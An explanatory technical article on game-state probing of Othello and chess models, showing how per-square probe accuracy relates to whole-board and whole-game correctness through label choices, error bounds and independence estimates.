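# From per-square probe accuracy to whole-board correctness in game-state probing

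## How a board is read out of a model that only sees moves

Game-state probing is a method from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks. It tests whether a neural network trained on records of a game encodes the board position in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The network receives only moves as input. Researchers train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict what stands on each square from the activations. On Othello and chess, the best probes get about 99% of squares right. Othello suits the method because its rules are short and a simple program can always compute the true board.

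### The rules of Othello

Two players, Black and White, share a board of 8 by 8 squares. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, play starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken line, along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. All the enclosed discs flip to the mover's colour, and a move that would flip nothing is illegal. A player who has a legal move must make one, and a player who has none forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither side can move, sometimes with squares still empty. Discs never leave the board or change square, so a game can last at most 60 moves, one for each square that is empty at the start.

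The federation's sample game shows a flip. Letters name the columns, and numbers name the rows from the top. White starts on D4 and E5, and Black starts on E4 and D5. Black plays C4, which puts the white disc on D4 between C4 and E4 and turns it black. White replies C3, which puts D4 on a diagonal between C3 and E5 and turns it white again. D4 has changed colour twice in two moves, but the game record contains only "C4, C3". D4 never appears in any game record because the square is occupied from the start.

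The list of moves directly shows which squares are empty, but working out who owns the others requires following the flips. The result also depends on the rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) built a variant of Othello in which a move flips only the outermost two enclosed discs. Many lists of moves are legal in both games but produce different boards.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that the game records don't mark forfeited turns, so the same colour just appears twice in a row. Counting moves to work out whose turn it is therefore sometimes gives the wrong player, so they always replay the game instead.

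### Othello-GPT

Most of this research uses Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained and released in *Emergent World Representations*. It is a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with eight layers and about 25 million adjustable weights. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square on which a player can put a disc, and each game is a sequence of these words. The words are only labels, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4.

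(Anyone comparing results square by square should check the labels first. Li and colleagues letter the rows instead of the columns and start from the mirror image of the official position, so their four opening moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4, where the federation has C4, D3, E6 and F5.)

The model turns each move into a vector of 512 numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at each move, using only the vectors at that move and earlier ones. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the latest move into a score for every possible next move. Training adjusts the weights so that the move actually played gets a high probability. For example, the activations at layer 6 after move 20 are 512 numbers that depend only on the first 20 moves.

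Li and colleagues trained one model on 20 million generated games of random legal moves, which contain no strategy, so the only thing to learn from them is which moves are legal. They trained a second model on about 140,000 championship games between people. On games outside its training data, the random-game model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. Sampling whole games is a harder test than checking the top prediction, because a single illegal move makes the whole game count as a failure. Cao and colleagues sampled 1,000 games from the random-game model's probabilities, and 885 were legal from beginning to end.

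### Why anyone wants the board

A model could reach such scores in more than one way. Li and colleagues framed their experiment as a test of the view that networks trained to predict sequences memorise "surface statistics", long lists of correlations with no model of the process behind them. They ruled out the simplest version, that the network memorises whole games, by training a new model without any games that started with one particular move of the four possible openings. This removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data, yet the new model's error rate was only 0.02%.

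A network that produces legal moves might rely on many partial rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which, or it might keep track of the position and work out the legal moves from there, as a human player would. Legal output alone does not distinguish the two very well, so researchers look for a representation of the board inside the network.

I use "world model" in essentially the sense given by Chawla and colleagues, to mean an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. In Othello, that state is the board and whose turn it is. They also list replications of the Othello finding across several architectures and training set-ups, so the finding does not depend on one set of weights.

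Cao and colleagues are more cautious. They draw on earlier experiments with models trained on championship games to warn that legal-move prediction and board decoding can both be nearly perfect in a model that has probably memorised the statistics of its usual sequences. A decoded board is evidence of state tracking, but the strength of that evidence depends on the details of the measurement.

### Training a probe

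Cao and colleagues give a recent and fully specified recipe. They run 20,000 games through the model with its weights fixed and store the activations from one chosen layer at each move. A game engine, an ordinary program that applies the rules, replays the same moves to supply the true contents of all 64 squares. The researchers discard the first move of each game, where the activation vector's magnitude is about 13 times as large as elsewhere, and keep the next 58. This gives 1,160,000 activation vectors, each paired with the true board.

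The probe itself is usually a separate classifier for each square. In the notation of Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, lightly simplified, a linear probe for square $s$ is

$$p_s = \mathrm{softmax}(W_s h)$$

Here $h$ is the vector of 512 activations and $W_s$ is a table of weights with 3 rows and 512 columns, one row for each label the square can have. The labels are either black, white and empty, or mine, theirs and empty as seen by the player to move. Multiplying $W_s$ by $h$ gives each label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For example, scores of 4, 1 and −2 become roughly 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. The probe predicts the label with the highest probability.

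Training adjusts only the probe's weights, which start at arbitrary values, to reduce the cross-entropy loss. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the true label. With the probabilities just mentioned, it is about 0.05 if the first label is true and about 3 if the second is. A probe for the whole board has 64 × 3 = 192 rows of 512 weights, or 98,304 weights to fit. A non-linear probe adds a hidden layer between the activations and the scores, so it can do more computation of its own.

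The last step is to test the probe on games that played no part in fitting it. Cao and colleagues use 70% of their games for training, 15% for validation (deciding when to stop) and 15% for the final test, and no game contributes positions to more than one part. Li and colleagues instead split pairs of activations and square labels at random, 8 to 2, so neighbouring positions from one game can end up in both parts. Because positions one move apart share most of their discs, this could somewhat inflate the probe's measured accuracy.

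The amount of data varies a lot between studies. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) had 3.5 million game sequences available for training, though their probes stopped improving after about 100,000 samples. They tested on 1,000 unseen games. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on baselines and ceilings in probing, used only 1,000 games in total.

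The choice of games can also distort the result. In the collection that Cao and colleagues used, a file-size limit had removed most of the games with one of the four openings. That opening makes up 10.78% of the games instead of the 25% required by the board's symmetry. They warn that this imbalance, which comes from the data and not the model, can skew the averages for individual squares.

### Two ways to score it

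Once the probe has predicted the test boards, there are two natural ways to count. Per-square accuracy is the share of all square predictions that are right. Whole-board accuracy is the share of positions in which every square is right at once. Write $c_{n,s}$ for a mark that is 1 if the probe is right about square $s$ in position $n$ and 0 if it is wrong. For $N$ test positions,

$$A_{\text{square}} = \frac{1}{64N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{s=1}^{64} c_{n,s} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{board}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\prod_{s=1}^{64} c_{n,s}$$

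The product in the second formula is 1 only if all 64 marks are 1, so a single wrong square makes the whole position's score 0.

Two probes can have the same per-square accuracy but get different numbers of whole boards right. Suppose each probe predicts the same four positions on a toy board with four squares, and each gets 12 of the 16 squares right. If Probe A makes all four of its mistakes in the last position, it gets three boards right, while Probe B, which makes one mistake in each position, gets none right.

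| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 4 of 4 right | 3 of 4 right |
| Position 2 | 4 of 4 right | 3 of 4 right |
| Position 3 | 4 of 4 right | 3 of 4 right |
| Position 4 | 0 of 4 right | 3 of 4 right |
| Per-square accuracy | 12/16 = 75% | 12/16 = 75% |
| Whole-board accuracy | 3/4 = 75% | 0/4 = 0% |

The two probes have the same per-square accuracy, but Probe A recovers three out of four whole boards and Probe B recovers none. The published average can't distinguish them because it doesn't show which mistakes occurred on the same board. A researcher who still has the individual predictions can compute both per-square accuracy and whole-board correctness with almost no extra work.

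How much one wrong square matters depends on what the board is used for. In the sample game after C4 and C3, Black can play D3 because the white disc on D4 lies between D3 and the black disc on D5. If a probe reports D4 as black and gets every other square right, it scores 63 of 64, more than 98%, but D3 is illegal on the board it reports because the move encloses nothing. Some other mistakes would leave the list of legal moves unchanged. But if the claim is that the state of the game can be reconstructed from the activations, any wrong disc matters, because it makes the board a different state.

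*How High Is 0.6?* puts the ceiling for this task at exactly 1 because the moves determine the board completely, so a shortfall cannot be blamed on the input.

Per-square accuracy is still the usual headline figure. Nanda and colleagues did apply the stricter criterion in one analysis. To work out the order of the computation, they compared the earliest layer at which the probe had all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the model's move predictions were right. Their main table of probe results, however, gives accuracy by square.

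### The chess probes and a reader's question

Chess is harder to probe because there are more kinds of piece to tell apart. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers of 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from Lichess. The models read the text of each game ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3...") one character at a time and learned only to predict the next character. Each square has 13 possible labels (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour), so the table of weights for a square grows to 512 by 13. Karvonen fitted one set of 64 linear probes for White's moves and another for Black's, using 10,000 games for training and another 10,000 for testing, none of which the models had trained on.

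Karvonen first published the work as a blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, on 3 January 2024. The post reported that the probe classified 99.2% of squares correctly over 10,000 games, and showed one position in which it had reconstructed the whole board correctly. It did not report how often that happened. In the comments, a reader wrote that 99.2% of squares would be consistent with getting only 50% of positions right, and asked, "Did you check position accuracy?"

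## Choosing which board the probe must report

Position accuracy can be measured only after deciding which board counts as the position. Chawla and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant called DelFlank, in which a move removes the enclosed discs instead of flipping them. On lists of moves that are legal in both games, layer 5 probes were about 99% accurate for the ordinary board and about 67% accurate for the DelFlank board. Both probes used the same activations, and their scores differed because they had to report different boards.

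Even within one game, a researcher has to decide how to label the squares, which squares and which moments to score, and what to do about facts that aren't on any square.

### Colour or ownership

Li and colleagues trained linear probes to report absolute labels (black, white, empty). Even at the best layer, the probes got 20.4% of squares wrong, compared with 26.7% for probes on a network with random weights. Adding a hidden layer to the probe cut the error to 1.7%. They concluded that if the model represented the board at all, it didn't do so in a simple linear form.

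Nanda's 2023 blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes how he came to a different view. While looking at single neurons in the same model, he noticed that some fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. These two colour patterns are the same pattern in terms of ownership, with their disc on D1 and my disc on E2.

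When Nanda and colleagues switched from absolute to relative labels (mine, theirs, empty), the best linear probe on Li's model went from 75.0% to 99.6% of squares correct. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own model and got almost the same result, 75.8% with absolute labels and 99.5% with relative ones. They point out that ownership is the natural choice for a model that predicts both players' moves, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's, so the same computation works for both colours.

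To see why a linear probe fails on colour, consider how colour depends on ownership and on whose turn it is:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| My disc | black | white |
| Their disc | white | black |

A disc is white when exactly one of the statements "the disc is mine" and "Black is to move" is true. Logicians call this relation exclusive-or, and no weighted sum can reproduce it. Let $m$ be +1 for my disc and −1 for theirs, and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Suppose a linear probe answers "black" whenever

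$$am + bt + k > 0$$

The two black cells of the table require $a + b + k > 0$ and $-a - b + k > 0$. Adding these gives $k > 0$. The two white cells require $a - b + k < 0$ and $-a + b + k < 0$. Adding these gives $k < 0$, so no choice of weights satisfies all four inequalities.

If the four cells are equally common, the weights that minimise the training loss are all zero, so the probe guesses evenly between black and white. It can still recognise empty squares. On average over a full game, about 30 of the 64 squares are empty, so getting all of those right and half of the other 34 gives 47 out of 64, or 73%. That is close to the 75% that both groups measured.

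A probe with a hidden layer avoids this problem. The colour is $|m + t| - 1$, which is +1 for black and −1 for white, and two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value. Nanda speculated that Li's non-linear probe had learned something like this, decoding ownership and the side to move separately and then combining them.

The evidence fits his guess well. He trained one linear probe with colour labels only on positions where Black was to move, and another only on positions where White was. The Black-to-move probe was nearly perfect, and the directions that separated black from white in the two probes were almost exact opposites. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, later trained a linear probe that predicted which colour moves next with more than 99% accuracy. A probe can therefore recover both whether a piece belongs to the player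 to move and which colour that player is, which together determine the piece's colour.

So the 20% error came from the choice of labels, and the board was linearly readable. A low score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent the board unless the researcher has also tried other ways of describing the board.

Making relative labels takes one line of code. alfredclwong (2025), in *othello gpt 0*, encodes black as +1, empty as 0 and white as −1, then reverses the signs in every other position. It is easy to get the numbering wrong, because an "odd" position has Black to move if the count starts at zero but White to move if it starts at one. This is harmless within a single study, since it only swaps two names, but it matters to anyone who combines probes or labels from different studies.

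The other mistake, alternating players through an unmarked forfeit, is more serious. A script that does this swaps "mine" and "theirs" on every disc until another forfeit corrects the turn order. With 54 discs on the board, a probe that got every owner right would then score only 10 out of 64, because only the empty squares would match. Baldwin avoids this by converting each board according to who actually moves next.

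### Which squares count

Probes are usually scored on all 64 squares, but they can also be scored on only the 60 where a player can put a disc. The other four, in the centre, are never empty, so Nanda counts 64 directions for ownership but only 60 for emptiness. Leaving out the centre gives every scored square the same three possible labels. But the centre discs can flip like any others, and a 60-square score would count a board as fully correct even if the probe got all four wrong.

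A researcher can also score only the occupied squares, which focuses the test on flips. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe to separate empty squares from occupied ones, and it was already 98.9% accurate partway through the first layer. Including empty squares therefore raises the average but gives little evidence of whether the model tracks flips.

The effect is easy to calculate in the extreme case where every mistake falls on a disc. If $A$ is the accuracy over all 64 squares and $d$ is the number of discs, the accuracy on discs alone is

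$$1 - \frac{64(1 - A)}{d}$$

If $A$ is 99%, this gives 98.1% for a board with 34 discs and 95.4% for a board with 14 discs, the number after ten moves.

Scoring only occupied squares requires using the true board to select them, so the score no longer measures whether the probe could reconstruct the position by itself. The researcher should also say whether the probe may still answer "empty" on those squares, because choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among three.

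### Which moments count

After $t$ moves of an Othello game, $60 - t$ squares are empty. That is 92% of the board after the first move and less than 2% after the 59th, so the mix of positions determines how much empty squares count in the average per-square accuracy.

Nanda left out the first five and last five moves of each game because the model seemed to behave strangely there. He believed Li and colleagues had used whole games, so he said his task was somewhat easier than theirs. Nanda and colleagues later saw probe accuracy drop towards the end of the game, so leaving out the last moves probably raises the score.

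Some studies fit separate probes to alternate moves, as Karvonen did in chess. If every position comes from White's moves, "white" and "mine" refer to the same pieces, so colour labels work as relative labels. A high linear score with colour labels therefore conflicts with the exclusive-or argument only if the probe covered both players' moves at once.

For chess models that read text one character at a time, an evaluator must also choose which characters to score and which board to expect at each. The text "2.Nf3" has five characters but describes one change to the board. After the "N", the knight's destination is still unknown, so the probe can fairly be expected to report only the board before the move. Scoring every character would also count the same board several times. Karvonen's published code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, stores a board for every character. Its script for editing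 the model's board then selects the places in the text that belong to White's moves. Othello-GPT doesn't have this problem because each move is a single token.

### What the squares leave out

Even 64 correct squares may not give the whole state of the game, because the legal moves also depend on whose turn it is. In Othello's opening position, Black can play C4, D3, E6 or F5. If White were to move on the same board, the legal moves would instead be C5, D6, E3 and F4.

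The side to move is therefore part of the state, and absolute labels leave it out. Relative labels contain everything needed to work out the legal moves now and later, provided that "mine" means the player who actually moves next. They omit only which player is called Black.

Baldwin's probe for the next colour addresses the missing part directly, but its score of more than 99% is less impressive than it looks, because forfeits are uncommon and, without them, the number of moves played is enough to tell whose turn it is. A better test would score the probe only on positions that follow an unmarked forfeit. Chawla and colleagues include a word for a skipped turn in their model's vocabulary. If the move list contains that word at each forfeit, counting the entries always gives the right answer.

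Chess has more hidden parts. A full state contains:

- the piece, if any, on each of the 64 squares
- the side to move
- castling rights, up to two for each player, which end when the king or the rook concerned moves
- the square, if any, on which a pawn can make an en passant capture
- the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, which the fifty-move rule needs
- the earlier positions, which the rule on repetition needs

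Two games can reach the same arrangement of pieces on the 64 squares and still differ in the rest of the game state. If White's rook leaves h1 and later returns, the board can look the same as before, but White can no longer castle on that side. Similarly, if White has a pawn on e5 and Black has one on d5, White can capture en passant if the black pawn has just moved there from d7, but not if it stopped on d6 on the way.

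Karvonen's 13 labels per square cover the pieces, and the choice between the two sets of probes gives the side to move. The labels leave out castling rights, en passant, and the move count and earlier positions needed to apply the two draw rules. Castling rights and en passant change which moves are legal, so the target should include them if the claim is that the activations contain enough information to generate the legal moves. That claim doesn't require the move count or earlier positions, which affect only whether the game is a draw.

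### The published scores side by side

The table lists the best-known scores with the choices behind them. Every score covers the full 64 squares. The rows from 2022 to 2024 are early results, included as history.

| Work | Game and probe | Labels | Positions | State beyond the squares | Accuracy per square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | Othello, non-linear | absolute | whole games, as Nanda understood it | side to move left out | 98.3% |
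| Nanda and colleagues, 2023 | Othello, linear | relative, by odd and even moves | 1,000 unseen games | side to move assumed to alternate | 99.6% |
| Hazineh and colleagues, 2023 | Othello, linear | relative, by length of the move list | held-out data | side to move assumed to alternate | 99.5% |
| Karvonen, 2024 | chess, linear | 13 per square, relative through separate probes | White's and Black's moves, 10,000 unseen games | no castling, en passant or draw rules | 99.6% (16 layers), 99.1% (8 layers) |
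| Chawla and colleagues, 2026 | Othello, linear | relative | move lists legal in two games, layer 5 only | vocabulary has a word for a skipped turn | about 99% |

These numbers are not a ranking. Li's 98.3% and Nanda's 99.6% come from the same model, but the probes, labels and test data all differ, so the 1.3-point gap has no single explanation. Chawla and colleagues plot their general accuracies by layer, and the table uses the figure from the comparison with DelFlank.

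Baldwin, who labelled by the true player to move, reports more than 97% for layers 5 to 8. Forfeits may not explain the lower score, because he also trained his own model on a quarter as many games as Li and colleagues used.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report another well-known figure, an accuracy of up to 99% in what they call "unsupervised grounding", meaning that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board. This figure does not belong in the table because they did not train a probe to report what stands on each square. They gave the same moves to two models, fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and measured how well the results lined up. Their similarity scores range from 69.2% to 97.2%. Two models could agree that closely and still share the same mistakes about who owns a disc,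 so the scores are weak evidence of how many squares either model has right.

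## Converting square accuracy into board accuracy

Once a study has settled which board its probe must report, the probe's per-square accuracy sets limits on its whole-board accuracy. A probe that gets 99.2% of squares right must get between 48.8% and 99.2% of whole boards right. The 50% in a reader's question to Karvonen was therefore close to the worst case. Where a probe falls between those limits depends on how often its mistakes occur on the same board.

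### The limits

Here $a$ is per-square accuracy and $B$ is whole-board accuracy. The probe gets a fraction $1-a$ of squares wrong, so it averages $64(1-a)$ errors per 64-square board. At 99.2% accuracy, this is 64 × 0.008 = 0.51, or about one wrong square for every two boards.

$B$ is lowest when the mistakes are spread as thinly as possible. Every board with an error has at least one wrong square, so the share of boards with errors can't be larger than the average number of wrong squares per board. This gives

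$$B \ge 1 - 64(1-a)$$

The two sides are equal when no board has more than one wrong square. The guarantee disappears once $a$ falls to 63/64, or 98.44%. Boards then average one wrong square each, so every board might have exactly one, and the probe might never get a whole board right.

For the upper limit, write $a_s$ for the accuracy on square $s$. A board can't be right unless its hardest square is right, so

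$$B \le \min_s a_s \le a$$

To reach $B = a$, a probe would have to get all 64 squares wrong on every board where it made any mistake. Real probes don't fail like that, if only because they recognise empty squares so easily. How far below $a$ the true value lies depends on one further number. Let $k$ be the average number of wrong squares on the boards that have at least one. Then

$$1 - B = \frac{64(1-a)}{k}$$

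This is exact, because multiplying the share of boards with errors by $k$ gives the average number of wrong squares per board. Readers can therefore calculate $B$ for any study that publishes $a$ and $k$. At 99.2% per square, $B$ is 48.8% if $k$ is 1, 74.4% if $k$ is 2 and 93.6% if $k$ is 8.

### The independence estimate

Without $k$, the usual shortcut is to treat the squares as independent, meaning that a mistake on one square makes a mistake on any other neither more nor less likely. Probabilities then multiply:

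$$B = \prod_{s=1}^{64} a_s \qquad \text{or, if all squares are equally hard,} \qquad B = a^{64}$$

For a per-square accuracy of 99.2%, this gives $0.992^{64} = 0.598$, or about 60%. The table applies all three formulas to published Othello and chess scores. The highest possible $B$ is the per-square accuracy in the second column.

| Probe | Per-square accuracy | Wrong squares per board | Lowest possible B | B if independent |
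|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, non-linear | 98.3% | 1.09 | 0% | 33% |
| *How High Is 0.6?*, linear | 98.6% | 0.90 | 10.4% | 41% |
| Karvonen's blog post, linear | 99.2% | 0.51 | 48.8% | 60% |
| Cao and colleagues, linear | 99.37% | 0.40 | 59.7% | 67% |
| Nanda and colleagues, linear | 99.6% | 0.26 | 74.4% | 77% |

Probes with nearly equal per-square accuracy can have very different whole-board accuracy. When per-square accuracy is near 100%, a drop of 0.1 points can lower whole-board accuracy by up to 6.4 points. Cao and colleagues compared their linear probe with a tensor product probe, which shares weights across squares and so needs only 57.6% as many. The tensor product probe scored 99.20% per square, and the linear probe scored 99.37%. If errors are independent, this 0.17-point gap becomes a 7-point gap in whole-board accuracy (60% against 67%). The whole-board gap could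 also vanish or reverse, since a probe that shares weights across squares might make more of its mistakes on the same boards.

The same multiplication affects the choice of layer. Cao and colleagues read the board at layer 5 because accuracy there was 99.40% on 1,000 games, close to the 99.48% at layer 6, and they reasonably treated the difference as negligible. If errors on different squares are independent, those scores mean that 68% and 72% of boards are entirely correct. Whole-board accuracy is therefore a better basis for choosing the layer when the whole board is needed.

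The conversion also widens the uncertainty. *How High Is 0.6?* reports a per-square accuracy of 98.5% for its non-linear probe with relative labels, with an interval from 98.0% to 98.9%. If errors on different squares are independent, this 0.9-point interval becomes a range from 27% to 49% of boards fully correct. Doubt about independence adds further uncertainty.

Some squares are harder than others, but this barely changes the estimate of board accuracy. Suppose a probe averages 99.2% because it gets 60 squares right 99.9% of the time and the other four only 88.7% of the time. Multiplying the square accuracies gives 58%, close to the 60% for equally accurate squares. The upper limit changes much more, from 99.2% to 88.7%, because the whole board can't be right more often than its least accurate square. Measuring accuracy by square is therefore useful for ruling out high values of $B$.

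### Mistakes that share a board

The weak point of the estimate is its assumption that errors on different squares are independent. Chawla and colleagues call their probe's 64 classifiers independent, but this only means that each has its own weights. They all read the same 512 activations, so if the activations misrepresent something that affects many squares, many classifiers will be wrong at once.

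Two probes that both get 99.53% of squares right, an average of 0.30 wrong squares per board, can differ widely in how many boards contain an error. If the first never makes more than one error per board, 30% of its boards have an error. If the second is wrong about whose turn it is in 1% of positions, swaps the owners of 30 discs in each, and is otherwise perfect, only 1% of its boards have an error. If errors were independent across squares, the figure would be 26% for both.

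| | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong squares on a board with an error | 1 | 30 |
| Boards with an error | 30% | 1% |
| Per-square accuracy | 99.53% | 99.53% |
| Whole-board accuracy | 70% | 99% |

In Othello, the second pattern could arise when a model loses track of whose turn it is after an unmarked forfeit and swaps "mine" and "theirs" across the whole board. A missed flip would cause a smaller cluster of errors, because one move can turn several discs in a line. Both mechanisms push $B$ above the independence estimate.

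Dependence can also push $B$ below the estimate if errors tend to fall on different boards. This happens when nearly every board has one wrong square, but which square is wrong varies from board to board. At 99.2% per-square accuracy, $B$ can't fall far below the estimate of 60%, which is only 11 points above the lowest possible value and 39 points below the highest. At 98.6% it can fall further, because the estimate is 41% and the lowest possible value is 10%.

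### Easy and hard positions

The estimate can fail even when the squares are independent within each position, because some positions are harder than others. Suppose half the test positions are easy and the probe gets every square right, while in the other half it gets each square right 98.4% of the time. The overall average is 99.2%, as before. But the share of boards right is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.984^{64}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.356) = 0.68$$

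which is 68% and not the 60% obtained by raising the overall average to the 64th power. The easy half contributes perfect boards, and the hard half can't cancel them out.

Averaging per-square accuracy across positions before raising it to the 64th power can only lower the estimate of board accuracy or leave it unchanged, because the 64th-power curve bends upwards. Positions in Othello games vary a lot in difficulty, since the early boards are nearly empty and few discs have flipped. Applying the formula separately at each move number and then averaging the results removes only part of the error, because positions at the same move number also differ in difficulty.

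### Chess boards read from images

Both per-square and whole-board accuracy are available for a computer vision system that reads chess positions from pictures. *Chess Position Recognition using Faster R-CNN* (Govind and Arandjelović, 2026) describes the system. One network finds and identifies the pieces, another locates the board, and the system combines their outputs while enforcing limits such as one king per side. The scoring problem is the same as in probing, with 64 squares and 13 possible labels for each, although the system involves no probe or game-playing model.

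On 342 computer-generated test images, the system got 99.57% of squares right and 76.61% of boards perfect. Independence predicts 75.9%. The authors compare it with Chesscog, an earlier system by Wölflein and Arandjelović, which had 99.77% of squares right and 93.86% of boards perfect. Because the comparison also includes the share of boards with at most one mistake, one can check more than the share of perfect boards:

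| | Perfect | One wrong square | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govind and Arandjelović, measured | 76.6% | 19.9% | 3.5% |
| Prediction from independence | 75.9% | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Chesscog, measured | 93.9% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| Prediction from independence | 86.3% | 12.7% | 1.0% |

The newer system's results match the prediction in every column. With 342 images, the sampling error on the share of perfect boards is about 4.5 points either way, so there could still be moderate dependence. The system's typical mistake is to add a pawn when it mistakes the head of a larger piece for one. This usually affects one square and has little to do with the rest of the board.

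Chesscog beats the prediction by more than 7 percentage points because most of its wrong squares are concentrated on very few boards. It averages 0.147 wrong squares per board. Boards with exactly one wrong square account for 0.058 of that, so the other 0.089 must fall on the 0.3% of boards with two or more, or about 30 wrong squares on each. The percentages fit a test set of 342 boards in which 321 were perfect, 20 had one mistake and one had about 30.

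That single board explains the whole discrepancy. Without it, independence predicts 94.3% perfect boards and the measured share is 94.1%. The likely cause is the order in which Chesscog works. It locates the board first and then examines each square, so if it gets the grid wrong, the later steps look in the wrong places. (Chesscog also receives the board's orientation as an input, while the newer system has to work it out, so the two scores don't measure quite the same task.)

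The good fit only weakly supports using $a^{64}$ with a probe. Most mistakes in a picture have a local cause, such as one piece hiding another, but a probe's mistakes can come from an error about whose turn it is or from a missed flip, and these affect several squares at once.

### Exact states in Chess-World-Model

Walker and Lyons (2026) report a much larger set of paired scores in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, a benchmark that tests whether a network can work out the state of a chess game from its moves. Their results show how per-label scores relate to exact ones over millions of positions. But Walker and Lyons train their networks directly on the true states, so the results can't show whether a model that learned only to predict moves represents the board internally.

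The training data are 10 million human games from Lichess. Each move is a single token that combines the starting square, the destination and any promotion. After every move, the network must output 75 labels:

- 64 labels for the squares, each with 13 possible values
- one for the side to move and four for castling rights
- two for en passant, giving the file and the rank of the target square
- four for two counters, the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move and the number of the current move

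The 75 labels leave out only the earlier positions needed for the repetition rule. A state counts as exact if all 75 labels are right, so the formulas above apply with 75 in place of 64.

Walker and Lyons compare a transformer with three recurrent networks (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet), which keep a summary of the game and update it at each move. Each model comes in four sizes, from about 3 million to 43 million weights. There are three test sets of 10,000 games. The first contains human games, which average 69 single moves. The second contains games of random legal moves, which average about 328. The third contains the same random games, cut to match the lengths of the human games.

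The results for two of the largest networks are:

| Network and test games | Labels right | Exact states | Games with every state exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3, human | 100.00% | 99.99% | 99.76% |
| Mamba-3, random, cut to human length | 99.99% | 99.03% | 89.38% |
| Mamba-3, random, full length | 99.66% | 81.13% | 10.83% |
| Gated DeltaNet, human | 100.00% | 99.96% | 99.60% |
| Gated DeltaNet, random, cut to human length | 99.98% | 98.71% | 82.07% |
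| Gated DeltaNet, random, full length | 99.22% | 61.19% | 5.71% |

Gated DeltaNet's label accuracy is less than one percentage point lower on full random games than on human games, but its exact-state accuracy is almost 39 points lower. Most of that drop occurs because the random games are longer. When they are cut to human length, exact-state accuracy is 98.71%, so the unfamiliar style of play alone accounts for little more than one point. The cut games aren't a perfect control, because only random games that lasted long enough could be matched to the longer human ones.

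Memorised positions don't explain the high scores on human games. About 17% of the human test positions follow a move sequence that also occurs in the training games. When Walker and Lyons removed those positions, the largest networks still got between 99.93% and 99.98% of states exactly right. A network could still rely on patterns common in human play without having seen the exact sequence, and the random games test for this. Karvonen's probes were tested only on human games, so their scores may not carry over to random play.

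A model's rank also depends on whether the target is the 64 squares or the full state. In full random games, Gated DeltaNet gets all 64 squares right on 87.44% of boards, second to Mamba-3 at 92.08%. It ranks last on full states because it gets both counters right only 65.92% of the time. A chess probe that reports only the pieces should be compared with the 64-square figures.

These results also confirm that networks with nearly the same average label accuracy can differ widely in how many states they get exactly right. The smallest Mamba-3 network gets 98.57% of labels right on human games, and the largest Gated DeltaNet gets 98.60% right on full random games between single moves 240 and 260. The first gets every label right in 51.97% of states and the second in 13.23%. If label errors were independent, both would do so in about 34%.

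The models differ in $k$: Mamba-3 has 2.2 wrong labels per inexact state and Gated DeltaNet has 1.2, so Gated DeltaNet's mistakes are spread thinly over nearly all the states. This is probably because one of its counters is usually wrong at that stage. Very few human games last 240 single moves, so the network had little chance to learn such high move numbers.

Mixing easy and hard positions can make the independence estimate useless. The smallest transformer gets 85.39% of labels right in full random games. If errors were independent, about one state in 140,000 would be exact, but the measured share is 2.63%. That is roughly nine states per game, which is consistent with the network tracking the first few moves and then almost never being exact again.

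### From boards to whole games

The last column of the table gives a stricter score, which Walker and Lyons call trajectory exactness. A game counts only if the network gets every state in it right. The step from states to games works like the step from squares to boards. If a game has $T$ states, the average number of inexact states per game is $T(1-B)$, and the share of games with an error is at most that number.

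On random games cut to human length, 0.97% of Mamba-3's states are inexact and the average game has 70 positions, which gives an average of 0.68 inexact states per game. At least 32% of games must therefore be exact throughout. The measured share is 89.38%, compared with around 51% for a game of average length if errors were independent between positions. The measured share is higher because the errors cluster heavily. A game with any error has about six inexact states on average, probably because a misplaced piece stays misplaced until something else happens to it.

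Whole-game exactness is the right score for a claim that a model follows a game from beginning to end. $B$ is enough for the weaker claim that the board is usually recoverable at a given moment. The two scores can differ widely in Othello, where Cao and colleagues score 58 positions per game. A probe that gets 99% of boards right could still get a board wrong in 58% of games, if each wrong board were in a different game.

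### What probe studies publish instead

As of December 2026, no study of Othello or chess probes appears to report whole-board accuracy over a test set, though several recent ones go beyond a plain per-square average in other ways.

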